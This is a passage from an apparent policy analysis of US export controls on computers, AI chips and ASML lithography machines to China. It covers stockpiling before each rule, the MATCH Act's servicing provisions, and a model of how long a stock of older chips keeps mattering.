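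Earlier checks had not been very reliable. In 1994 GAO reviewed exports of nuclear-related goods from 1985 to 1992. According to Johnston, it found that embassies often sent local employees to do the checks unsupervised, which made deception easier, and that the embassy officials responsible lacked technical training. Such a visitor could confirm a cabinet's label and location but could hardly judge what the computer was calculating.

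The visits under the new act also depended on the host country's cooperation. China allowed none until it signed an agreement in 1998. In January 2002 a Commerce Department official, Michael Garcia, told a hearing that about 700 inspections were outstanding and that China had refused access to advanced computers with possible military uses.

Some of the outstanding visits were to computers that were no longer advanced enough to need a licence. The Clinton administration had argued that it would waste effort to visit every site regardless of the buyer's business or how often officials had already been there. If the threshold had stayed fixed, the rule would have required visits to ordinary desktop computers by 2004. Congress partly fixed this problem in October 1999, when it decided that any increase in the notification threshold would also apply to visits. Visiting the few machines near the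 top of the range would probably have been more useful than making several hundred visits to machines that anyone could buy.

### What happened to the conditions on older machines

Each increase in the threshold also affected computers already exported. Under section 750.7 of the US export regulations, special conditions on a licence stop binding the exporter and the foreign buyer once the rules would allow the same export without a licence or under a general exception. If an exception applies, its terms replace those conditions. The exporter remains liable for any earlier violation, and other export rules still apply to the machine.

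Suppose a company exported a 10,000 MTOPS computer to a Chinese university in 1997. The company needed a licence because the limit was 7,000, and the licence forbade the university to sell or lend the machine. The July 1999 change raised the civilian limit to 12,300, so the licence conditions would lapse once it took effect, less than three years after the sale. The lower limit for military buyers disappeared in 2000. After that, the university would no longer have to keep the promises it made to get the computer, though general bans on helping weapons programmes would still apply.

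This rule is sensible if the aim is to deny the buyer something scarce, since there is little point in holding a university to conditions on a machine when it could buy an equally fast one with none. It also spares officials from policing thousands of outdated computers. But the threshold rose because machines of that speed had become too common to control, and the old computer could still do everything it could when sold. Goodman and colleagues point out that the computing power a given problem needs does not increase over time, and usually falls as programmers find better methods, so a computer fast enough for a military weather forecast in 1997 was still fast enough in 2000, when its conditions had lapsed.

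## Chinese purchases of chips and chipmaking machines before US controls took effect

In the 1990s the United States repeatedly loosened its limits on computer exports, so a foreign buyer who could not get a computer one year could often buy it lawfully a few years later. Since August 2022 the United States has mostly tightened its limits on exports of AI chips and chipmaking machines. This has given Chinese companies good reason to buy before the next rule, and they have built up large stocks of chips, memory and chipmaking machines.

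### When it pays to buy early

A company that expects to need equipment later can buy it now or wait. If it waits, a restriction may arrive first. If it buys now, it ties up money, pays for storage and bears depreciation, which here means the fall in the price of equally useful equipment during the wait. Buying early pays if:

*p* × *L* > *i* + *s* + *d*

*p* is the probability of losing access, *L* is what that loss would cost the company, and *i*, *s* and *d* are the costs of interest, storage and depreciation.

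Suppose two companies each expect to need $100 million of equipment in two years. One needs lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and their price falls 5% a year. The other needs AI chips, and the price of a given amount of computing power falls 30% a year. Interest and storage together cost 6% a year, and losing access would cost either company $100 million.

| Cost of buying two years early | Machines | AI chips |
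|---|---|---|
| Interest and storage | $12 million | $12 million |
| Depreciation | $10 million | $51 million |
| Total | $22 million | $63 million |
| Probability of losing access that justifies buying early | Above 22% | Above 63% |

The machine buyer should stock up even if it thinks a restriction is fairly unlikely, but the chip buyer should do so only if it thinks a restriction is more likely than not.

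The example overstates the cost for a company that can use the chips immediately, since it gets two years of use from them while they are new. A ban can also raise chip prices inside China, which offsets some of the depreciation. But the basic difference between chips and machines remains and roughly fits what happened. The reported rushes for chips came in the months before a particular rule, while Chinese factories bought machines heavily for about three years.

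### The 2022 rules and the chips made to fit them

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it immediately needed a licence to export its A100 accelerator or the newer H100 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement put up to $400 million of sales at risk that quarter. AMD received similar instructions about its best accelerator. Chinese buyers had no formal notice, so they could not rush in orders before the requirement took effect.

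The US government allowed some grace periods, but they mainly protected companies outside China. Nvidia could keep filling orders for customers outside China through its Hong Kong logistics centre until September 2023. The Commerce Department published broader rules on 7 October 2022, and the chip restrictions took effect two weeks later. A temporary licence then let foreign companies keep using Chinese suppliers until April 2023 for goods they sold outside China. The South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix could keep equipping their own factories in China for a year.

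The October rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia cut the A100's connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, kept its calculating speed the same and sold it in China as the A800. In 2023 it did much the same with the H100, which became the H800. American gun makers had responded similarly to the 1994 assault weapons ban. Chinese companies could therefore keep buying nearly equivalent chips for another year, which made the A100s they already owned less important.

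DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose models drew worldwide attention in January 2025, used both kinds of chip. High-Flyer, the investment fund it grew out of, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the letters of August 2022. High-Flyer seems to have bought them for its own research rather than because it expected a ban, so they were part of the legacy stock but not the result of stockpiling.

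DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model says the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. A gap in the 2022 rule made the H800 lawful to export to China until October 2023, so by DeepSeek's account that gap mattered more for this model than chips bought before the rule. The figure leaves out earlier experiments, and outsiders cannot check it. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including some H100s, which Nvidia could not lawfully sell to China without a licence. DeepSeek has not confirmed this, so it is unclear how much of its computing power came from lawful purchases.

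### Orders before the rules of 2023, 2024 and 2025

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips because they feared new controls. About $1 billion was for roughly 100,000 A800s due that year, and the rest was for chips due in 2024. On 17 October the Commerce Department published a rule covering the A800 and H800 that was to take effect in 30 days. Six days later it told Nvidia that the rule applied to those chips immediately. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Nvidia might have to cancel about $5 billion of Chinese orders for 2024.

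Most of the chips due in 2024 therefore probably never arrived, and the order total greatly overstates the stock. The deliveries were still substantial. In November 2023 Tencent told investors that it had enough chips to develop its main AI model for at least a couple more generations. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s equaled only about 2% of the number of A800s that the four companies had reportedly ordered for 2023.

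Chinese companies next rushed to buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside an accelerator's processor and supply it with data. They could not yet make good HBM in quantity themselves. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling HBM from Samsung, and that China had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. The US published its restrictions on HBM on 2 December, and exporters had to comply by the end of that month.

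SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for about 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C accelerators, which need eight stacks each. Stockpiling parts can be more useful than stockpiling finished chips, since Huawei could put the memory into accelerators as it made them. The US rule restricted loose memory but not memory already packaged with a processor. SemiAnalysis alleged that some memory kept arriving after the rule because suppliers attached it to a cheap processor with weak solder and the buyer then removed it.

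In early 2025 Chinese companies rushed to buy the H20, a much slower chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits. The Information reported that they ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year, partly to run DeepSeek's models. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed an export licence. Buyers again received much less than they had reportedly ordered. Nvidia reported that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the restriction, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and parts.

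Washington let H20 sales resume that summer, but Beijing then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025. In December the Trump administration allowed sales of the much faster H200. It approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies over the next six months, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. The article also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had a say in Nvidia's comments on the conditions for those sales.

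The approved chips may not all have been delivered. Eastland reports that Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped selling licensed H200s. But if even a quarter of the approved chips arrived, they would outnumber the A800s ordered for 2023 by more than two to one. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills attached to the annual defence bill in December 2026, would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell generation and similar chips for at least 18 months, but Chinese companies would keep the older chips they had bought lawfully.

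### The stock of lithography machines

The Dutch company ASML makes most of the world's advanced lithography machines. The best ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Netherlands has blocked their sale to China since 2019. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The most capable of these are immersion machines, which hold a film of water between the lens and the silicon wafer to print finer patterns. Chinese factories can make advanced chips with them by exposing each layer several times, though this is slower and ruins more chips.

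The Dutch government announced limits on exports of the better immersion lithography machines in March 2023 and required licences from September. ASML could still deliver some machines under existing licences until the end of the year. In November 2023 China imported 16 lithography machines from the Netherlands for $762.7 million, up 1,050% in value, according to Evertiq's *China's lithography imports from the Netherlands rise 1050%*. The economist Sander Tordoir attributed the surge to a buying spree before the controls, in the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*. ASML, however, said at the time that much of the growth came from older Chinese orders, which it could finally fill because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs.

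The Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group that wants tighter controls, has published the fullest count. It estimates that Chinese chipmakers bought 343 immersion machines from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. About 270 are a single model, the NXT:1980i, which the first Dutch limits did not cover. Chinese factories bought about 90 of these in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than $13 billion, or around $73 million each.

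ASML's accounts allow only a rough check of these figures. ASML sold 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025, so if the figures are right, China took about 70% of them in 2024 and 68% in 2025. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, also found that most of ASML's immersion machines went to China in 2024.

CTS's figures also allow a rough estimate of the surge. China's share of ASML's immersion shipments was 26% in 2022, according to *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026), a Russian account of the same study. At that share, China would have bought about 68 machines in 2024 and 2025 instead of 179, which would put the surge at about 111 machines. This estimate is probably too high, because ASML had been leaving Chinese orders unfilled in 2022, and China was also expanding its production of ordinary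 chips for cars and appliances.

The Netherlands began requiring export licences for ASML's NXT:1980i chipmaking machines in September 2024. China still reportedly bought almost as many of them the next year, because officials could approve individual sales. China's share of ASML's machine sales did fall, from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 and 14% in the second quarter of 2026.

*Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes China's advanced 7-nanometre-class chips to DUV machines that companies stockpiled before the restrictions, rather than to Chinese inventions. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, uses DUV machines to make Huawei's AI processors.

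A factory can also use machines it bought for ordinary chips to make advanced ones. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack a Mole Chinese Companies* describes two factory buildings joined by a bridge that carries wafers. The US had blacklisted one building, but the other could import tools because it officially made only older chips. This resembles passing off, except that the false claim is about the machine's purpose, not its date of manufacture. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's network of factories would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, the fourth-largest total in the world.

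CTS estimates that a single NXT:1980i, with enough supporting equipment, could make more than 100,000 processors like the Ascend 910C in a year. That seems optimistic, because the factory also needs memory and many other tools. Industry insiders say about 40% of the chips are usable, compared with a normal 80%, according to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Even if the CTS estimate is ten times too high, China owns more than enough immersion machines for its present output of AI chips.

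### What the machines need from ASML

An immersion machine needs regular maintenance. Its laser fires thousands of times a second, and engineers have to replace the laser parts that wear out. They also have to clean or replace optical and water-handling parts, update software and recalibrate the machine as it drifts. Calibration matters most for advanced chips, because making them can require exposing one layer several times and lining up each exposure with the last. The NXT:1980i can do this to within about 2.5 nanometres. A machine that has drifted too far to make AI processors may still be able to make control chips for cars.

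ASML is currently allowed to do basic maintenance in China but not upgrades that would greatly improve performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. The US has wanted to end this maintenance too since at least 2024, when it sent an official to press the Dutch, according to Tom's Hardware's *The US wants ASML to stop servicing its advanced chipmaking tools*. Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt* reported that Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that the company already could not use American parts on a limited number of machines and that he expected a servicing ban to affect only a few factories. Later that year, Bits&Chips reported that the Dutch would let licences to service the best DUV machines expire.

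Nobody seems to have published measurements of how quickly output would fall if ASML's engineers left. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says, without giving a source, that the share of usable chips would decline within 12 to 18 months. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports a ban, says that ending service could make Huawei's machines obsolete "within a few years". Both periods are plausible, but neither organization has shown how it arrived at its estimate.

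Two earlier cases offer indirect evidence. American toolmakers withdrew from Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese memory maker, after the US blacklisted it in October 2018, and the company stopped production within months. In October 2022 they also withdrew engineers from YMTC, a larger memory maker. YMTC kept its factory running, and the analysis firm TechInsights found a new and very advanced YMTC chip in a product on sale in 2023. The outcomes may have differed because Fujian Jinhua still needed its suppliers to get its factory working, while YMTC had experienced staff and probably spare parts. YMTC is the better guide because most of China's immersion machines are in established factories. But the American companies supplied other kinds of tools, and a lithography machine may be harder to maintain.

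Factories could also take parts from some machines to keep others running. If they stripped one machine in three, a stock of 343 would shrink to about 229. A cut in servicing would therefore hurt ordinary chip production first, if Chinese companies gave AI chips priority and could share machines between factories.

### The MATCH Act and its servicing rules

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would restrict servicing of chipmaking machines, which would affect machines already sold as a ban on sales cannot. It would require US officials to negotiate matching controls with the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers. If those governments did not act in time, the US would apply its own controls to foreign companies, on the grounds that their machines contain American parts or technology.

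The bill defines servicing very broadly, to include installation, repair, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. Lawmakers have disagreed about how strictly to control it:

| Version | Servicing at the targeted factories | Time for allies to act |
|---|---|---|
| House and Senate bills, April 2026 | Licence required, with a policy of refusing it | 150 days, plus up to 90 |
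| House sponsor's revision, April 2026 | Licence required | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Amendment offered to the House defence bill, June 2026 | Licence required | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Final version, as reported in December 2026 | Licence required | About eight months |

The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) and the Senate bill published by the US Congress both included a policy of refusal. Michael Baumgartner, the House bill's sponsor, dropped it less than three weeks later in the House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* that the Senate version still had it in November. Eastland reports that negotiators then settled on a licence requirement without an outright ban.

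Congressional leaders had not released the final text when she reported this in early December, so it was not yet clear how officials would have to judge applications. Their standard could determine how much the change is worth to ASML. The June version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), states no policy for servicing licences in its main provisions, but it requires officials to certify each year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". This could mean that the US and its allies must use one standard, or that servicing applications face the presumption of denial in the preceding clause. Under the second reading, the licence requirement would come close to the original ban.

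The June text also has a grandfathering clause, which exempts factories in China that exist when the bill becomes law, as long as a company based outside the restricted countries still owns and runs them. Samsung could therefore keep servicing its Chinese plant. In April, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, listed Huawei, SMIC, YMTC and two other Chinese chipmakers, CXMT and Hua Hong, as targets. The June text no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, but it covers any Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips.

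The MATCH Act's sponsors argue that American toolmakers already face restrictions that their foreign competitors avoid. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* presents the bill as a way to apply the same rules to everyone. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, also says Beijing will use ASML's machines to build an industry that eventually drives ASML out of the market, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

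ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, replies that the restrictions would help Chinese competitors advance faster. According to IO+, he warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14% to 15%, which is €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion of ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion. ASML's service revenue in China is usually estimated at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, so Dassen's figure presumably includes lost machine sales there. ASML could also face penalties in China, which adopted decrees in 2026 against foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions.

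The Dutch government objects mainly to the part of the bill that gives the US jurisdiction over a Dutch company, which it calls unacceptable. It prefers to decide on licences case by case. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing in November that he aimed to stop the bill from passing. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China's government had attacked the bills as such a threat. Observers expect China to retaliate, perhaps by limiting exports of raw materials that Western manufacturers need.

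Independent analysts share some of ASML's concern. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge says in CNA's *China's home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* that Chinese lithography would get "a huge shot in the arm" if ASML had to withdraw its engineers. The pseudonymous lithography veteran @lithos_graphein (2026) asks in *Lithography War* what would happen to some 350 working machines if ASML left. The same writer told the Hindustan Times that a Chinese lithography company would probably take them over, hire ASML's local staff and take machines apart to learn from them.

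This is a serious objection, though it is stronger against a servicing ban than against a licence requirement. Chinese toolmakers are growing anyway. The broker Bernstein estimates they supplied 21% of China's chipmaking equipment in 2025, up from 16% in 2024. The bank UBS expects China to make immersion machines in volume within two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. Servicing is useful leverage only until then, and a ban might bring that date forward. Under a licence requirement, officials could allow routine repairs while refusing help with advanced production. ASML's engineers would also stay in the factories, where they can see what the machines are doing, as manufacturers' engineers could with exported supercomputers.

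### How much warning buyers get

Buyers get more warning than formal notice gives them, because the press often reports that officials are considering a rule long before they publish it.

| Restriction | Formal notice | Earlier public warning |
|---|---|---|
| A100 and H100, August 2022 | None | Little |
| A800 and H800, October 2023 | 30 days, cut to 6 | Press reports from June 2023 |
| High-bandwidth memory, December 2024 | 29 days | Press reports from July 2024 |
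| H20, April 2025 | None | Press reports from January 2025 |
| Better immersion machines, September 2023 | About six months | Press reports from January 2023 |
| MATCH Act | 240 to 300 days after it becomes law | Bill introduced in April 2026 |

Letters that take effect immediately work best when buyers don't expect them. The August 2022 letter surprised buyers, much as New Zealand's overnight order surprised gun owners in 2019. The H20 letter came after more than two months of press reports, and buyers used the time to place large orders. The letter still stopped most of those orders from arriving, which it might not have done if it had taken effect even a month later. Nvidia bore the cost, because it had already built chips it could no longer sell. Published rules with a delay are easier on suppliers but give them a reason to ship everything they can before the deadline. The Commerce Department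 evidently saw this as a problem by October 2023, when it cancelled most of the 30-day delay for the A800 and H800.

A bill gives buyers the longest warning. If the MATCH Act becomes law at the end of December 2026, the allies' deadline will fall in late August 2027, or late October with the extension, which is 17 to 19 months after the bill's introduction. To extend the deadline, officials must certify that the delay serves national security despite the risk of further stockpiling, and must report what they have done to prevent it. These conditions do not apply to the first 240 days. At the 2025 rate, Chinese factories could buy about 59 more NXT:1980i machines in that time unless the Dutch government refused the licences.

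## How durability and growth determine how long an old stock matters

Chinese factories can expect years of use from the lithography machines they bought before the controls, as long as ASML's engineers keep servicing them. The accelerators that Chinese companies bought in the same period may also run for years, but they soon become slow compared with newer chips. Whether an old stock still matters can be judged by how many items remain, what share of the total they make up, or what their owners can still do with them, and the three answers can differ enormously.

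### A model of the old stock

Suppose that every item in use on the cut-off date belongs to the legacy stock, and that nobody passes off new items as old. The model then needs five symbols:

- *S* is the size of the stock at the cut-off. For accelerators, this means total computing power rather than the number of chips.
- *w* is the share of the old stock that disappears each year.
- *g* is the factor by which the total stock, old and new together, grows each year.
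- *e* is the factor by which better algorithms raise the work a given chip can do each year.
- *t* is the number of years since the cut-off.

They give one formula for each meaning:

- The old stock that remains is *S* × (1 − *w*)ᵗ.
- Its share of the total is ((1 − *w*) ÷ *g*)ᵗ.
- The work it can do is *S* × ((1 − *w*) × *e*)ᵗ, in units of what the same computing power could do with the algorithms of the cut-off date.

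Suppose the total triples every year, 10% of the old chips disappear each year, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

| Years after the cut-off | Old stock remaining | Share of the total | Work it can do (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 81% | 9% | 7.3 |
| 3 | 73% | 2.7% | 20 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.24% | 143 |

After three years, nearly three quarters of the old stock still exists. It makes up less than 3% of the total stock but can do about twenty times as much work as it originally could.

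The old chips' share of the total depends far more on growth than on losses. Even if no old chips disappeared, they would be only 3.7% of the total after three years. Without growth in the total, the old stock would have to lose 70% a year to fall to 2.7% in the same time. Most of the older cases are closer to the situation without growth. The number of guns in Australia grew by about 64% in 28 years, so growth alone would not have made the old ones insignificant.

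### Wear, obsolescence and supplies

Old items go out of use for different reasons. Some wear out. Others work as well as they ever did but become obsolete because newer ones do the job better or more cheaply. Still others are in good condition but can't be used because the supplies they need are unavailable.

| Item | What usually ends its use | Evidence on lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with CFC air conditioning | Wear, or lack of refrigerant | Roughly 15 years for the car, but a leaking air conditioner needs new gas much sooner |
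| Registered machine guns | Very little, because owners repair them | No measured loss rate; guns from before 1986 still sell for five figures |
| Large magazines | Breakage, loss or surrender | No measured loss rate; Virginia crime data suggest that scarcity took most of a decade |
| Ivory | Very little | Centuries |
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Use, dilution or export | Half-lives of about 24,000 years (plutonium-239) and 700 million years (uranium-235) |
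| Lithography machines | Lack of parts and servicing | Many years with servicing; an unsourced estimate has output suffering 12 to 18 months after it stops |
| 1990s computers | Obsolescence | One maker said customers removed half within four years and nearly all within eight to ten |
| AI accelerators | Obsolescence | Cloud companies have retired several models after seven to nine years |

The figure for 1990s computers equals a loss of about 16% a year, but many owners sold their machines instead of scrapping them. Obsolescence can therefore reduce the number of old items officials can find without reducing the number that work. A restriction can also lower the loss rate, since owners keep exempt items longer.

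A constant yearly loss rate is an approximation that suits items that break at random. It fits poorly when a cut in supplies disables many items within months, or when companies replace equipment at a set age. Suppose every accelerator runs for exactly six years, and the computing power sold each year is 2.5 times that of the year before. Chips from the latest three years then provide 94% of all computing power. Only 6% of the stock would retire in the first three years after a cut-off, while 60% would retire in the sixth year.

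### How often accelerators fail

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3, which the company described in 2024. Meta ran 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these and faulty memory another 72. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out that Meta counted interrupted jobs, not dead chips. A chip can usually recover from a memory error by switching to a spare row of memory and restarting. Commentators often treat the interruptions as chip failures when they scale up those 220 events to a full year and conclude that 9% of H100s fail annually.

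Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) provide newer data on individual chips in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*. They analysed error logs from January 2022 to May 2024 from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and counted 63,253 errors on 848 GPUs of the Ampere generation, which includes the A100. But more than half were memory errors of one type, and a single chip produced 99% of those. Six GPUs had memory faults too serious for ordinary error correction to fix. Most of these faults occurred while staff were still testing the system, and staff probably replaced the six GPUs.

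The replacement counts Zeoli reports from the same machine imply that 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s needed replacing each year. These rates are based on only six replaced cards, apparently four A100s and two H100s, so the true rate for H100s could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1% and 3%. The H100s were also new, and Cui and colleagues found that they were busy only about 20% of the time, compared with about 51% for the A100s. Heavier use does not seem to make failures much more common, though. According to Zeoli, Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 of Nvidia's older V100 chips at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them ever had such a memory fault.

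*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM found much higher hardware failure rates in its AI systems, at 2% to 5% a month. Many of those failures needed repair by the vendor, so they were not permanent losses. But at those rates, an owner who could not get repairs or spare parts would lose 22% to 46% of the equipment in a year, before salvaging any parts. Accelerators may therefore depend on servicing more than the low replacement rates suggest, especially for an owner under sanctions.

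Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) repeats a claim by an unnamed Google engineer that heavily used GPUs last only one to three years. Zeoli traces this claim to a single post from 2024 and contrasts it with a statement by the head of Alphabet's AI infrastructure, who said in October 2025 that seven- and eight-year-old chips were still fully in use. Google's cloud service shut down its last P100s, a model about nine years old, in September 2026. Microsoft's cloud service had retired the V100 a year earlier, after eight years. Zeoli says chip failure was not the reason in either case. Nvidia had dropped the V100's generation from new versions of its main programming software in August 2025, so anyone still using a V100 has to stay with older versions.

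### The dispute over depreciation

Companies depreciate servers, which means they spread the cost over the years they expect to use them. Assuming a longer life lowers the yearly expense and raises reported profits. Microsoft extended its servers' assumed life from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet adopted six years in 2023. *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026) reports that Meta moved to 5.5 years in January 2025, which cut its depreciation for that year by $2.92 billion. Dr. Web's *Die KI-Bilanzlüge* reports that Amazon shortened the assumed life from six years to five.

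In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the technology companies of inflating their profits this way. He argued that Nvidia releases better chips every two or three years, and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied a year later that software can keep old hardware productive for longer, according to *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026).

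Falling rental prices at first supported Burry. By Zeoli's figures, an H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 and about $3.60 in early 2025, and one-year contracts fell to $1.70 that October. Prices then rose, with one-year contracts at $2.35 by March 2026 and short-term rental at $2.75 in September. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) takes the rents for older chips as evidence against Burry.

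Burry replies that the rents reflect shortages of memory and electricity rather than the chips' durability, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble*. He compares the boom with the late 1960s, when leasing companies assumed that IBM computers would earn rent for eight years. The computers kept working, but rents collapsed when IBM released a better model. He also disputes a chart that Nvidia showed investors in September 2026, because it derived the value of old GPUs from projected rents instead of actual resale prices. Evidence on resale is generally poor, and Rajgopal describes the market for used AI chips as thin, with prices that swing as it moves between shortage and glut.

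The two sides mostly disagree about money, and both positions are compatible with chips that physically last eight years or more. Rajgopal similarly argues that an old chip that still works does not prove the accounting right. For a government concerned about the legacy stock, the date when owners will stop running their chips matters more. An owner has reason to keep running a chip as long as the rent exceeds the running cost. Zeoli puts the running cost of an A100 at about $0.40 an hour for electricity and space. Six years after its launch, the chip rents for between $1.02 and $1.58 an hour, and the rent has fallen by about 18% a year. If that decline continues, the rent will reach the running cost in another five to seven years, when the oldest A100s will be 11 to 13 years old.

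Owners might retire old chips sooner if electricity is scarce, because a newer chip does more with the same power. But if Burry is right and rental prices collapse, old chips will also become cheap to buy. They could then move from large cloud companies, which officials can find, to many smaller owners.

### How fast the total is growing

The computing power of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Earlier growth was somewhat faster. Epoch AI estimated that the global stock tripled in 2025, and Stanford University's AI Index put growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year, as Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports. The index put the stock at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s in early 2026.

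Nvidia's earlier chips show how quickly growth reduces an old generation's share. By Epoch AI's estimates, Ampere chips provided 87% of the computing power of all Nvidia AI chips at the end of 2022 and 21% two years later. Their total computing power rose by about a tenth over those two years, but their share fell because Nvidia sold so many newer Hopper chips.

Growth looks even faster for some kinds of work. Epoch AI estimates that the number of requests the world's chips could serve at once, if they all ran AI agents, grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks and must keep a lot of text in memory, so the estimate accounts for memory and data movement speed as well as arithmetic. By this measure, a GB300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, has eight times the capacity of an H200, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*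 (2026), although its advantage in peak arithmetic is much smaller. The estimate is theoretical, and a test with a real model reached only about half the predicted speed on the GB300. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow because the next generation should improve on the GB300 by only about 2.2 times.

Nobody knows how long the overall growth will last. Five large American technology companies spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. Analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027. But growth in quarterly sales of computing power has slowed from roughly six times a year in 2023 to 2.5 times now, and Epoch AI finds weak signs of a further slowdown. If total computing power only doubled each year, chips from before a cut-off would still provide about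 12% of it after three years.

### What better algorithms do for old chips

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation, and many of these also work on old chips. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated how quickly this happens from more than 200 evaluations of models published between 2012 and 2023, using a statistical model to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more computing power and data. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which makes *e* about 2.8. The 95% confidence interval is five to 14 months, which gives a range for *e* of 1.8 to 5.3. Over three years, the gain would be 23-fold by the central estimate, 6-fold at the low end and 147-fold at the high end.

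Even that range may be too narrow for someone with a small number of old chips. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested important innovations from the same period by removing them one at a time from small models. Those innovations and others from published studies accounted for less than a 100-fold gain over the 11 years, while the earlier estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain. Most of the rest came from improvements that help more as a model gets larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A 100-fold gain in 11 years is about 1.5 times a year, or 3.5 times over three years.

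Both studies use data that end in 2023 and measure the cost of training. An owner of old chips may not need to train anything, because developers publish many capable models that anyone can download. With these open-weight models, the owner can benefit from other people's research and training without buying a new chip. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

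But developers increasingly design models for the newest hardware. A large model may not fit in the memory of a few old chips, and some recent gains come from calculating with numbers that have fewer bits, which older chips do not always support. The comparison between the GB300 and the H200 suggests that old chips could fall furthest behind at running agents. So *e* is probably lower for an old chip than for a new one, though it is unclear by how much.

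### The example with current estimates

In the table below, the first column repeats the original example. The second uses current growth, a 1% loss rate based on the measured replacements, and the central estimate of algorithmic progress. The third assumes that 25% of the old chips disappear each year, which might be realistic if an owner cannot get repairs or if most companies retire chips after about four years. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a typical lifespan of three to six years.

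| | Original example | Current estimates | High losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of the total (*g*) | 3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Yearly losses (*w*) | 10% | 1% | 25% |
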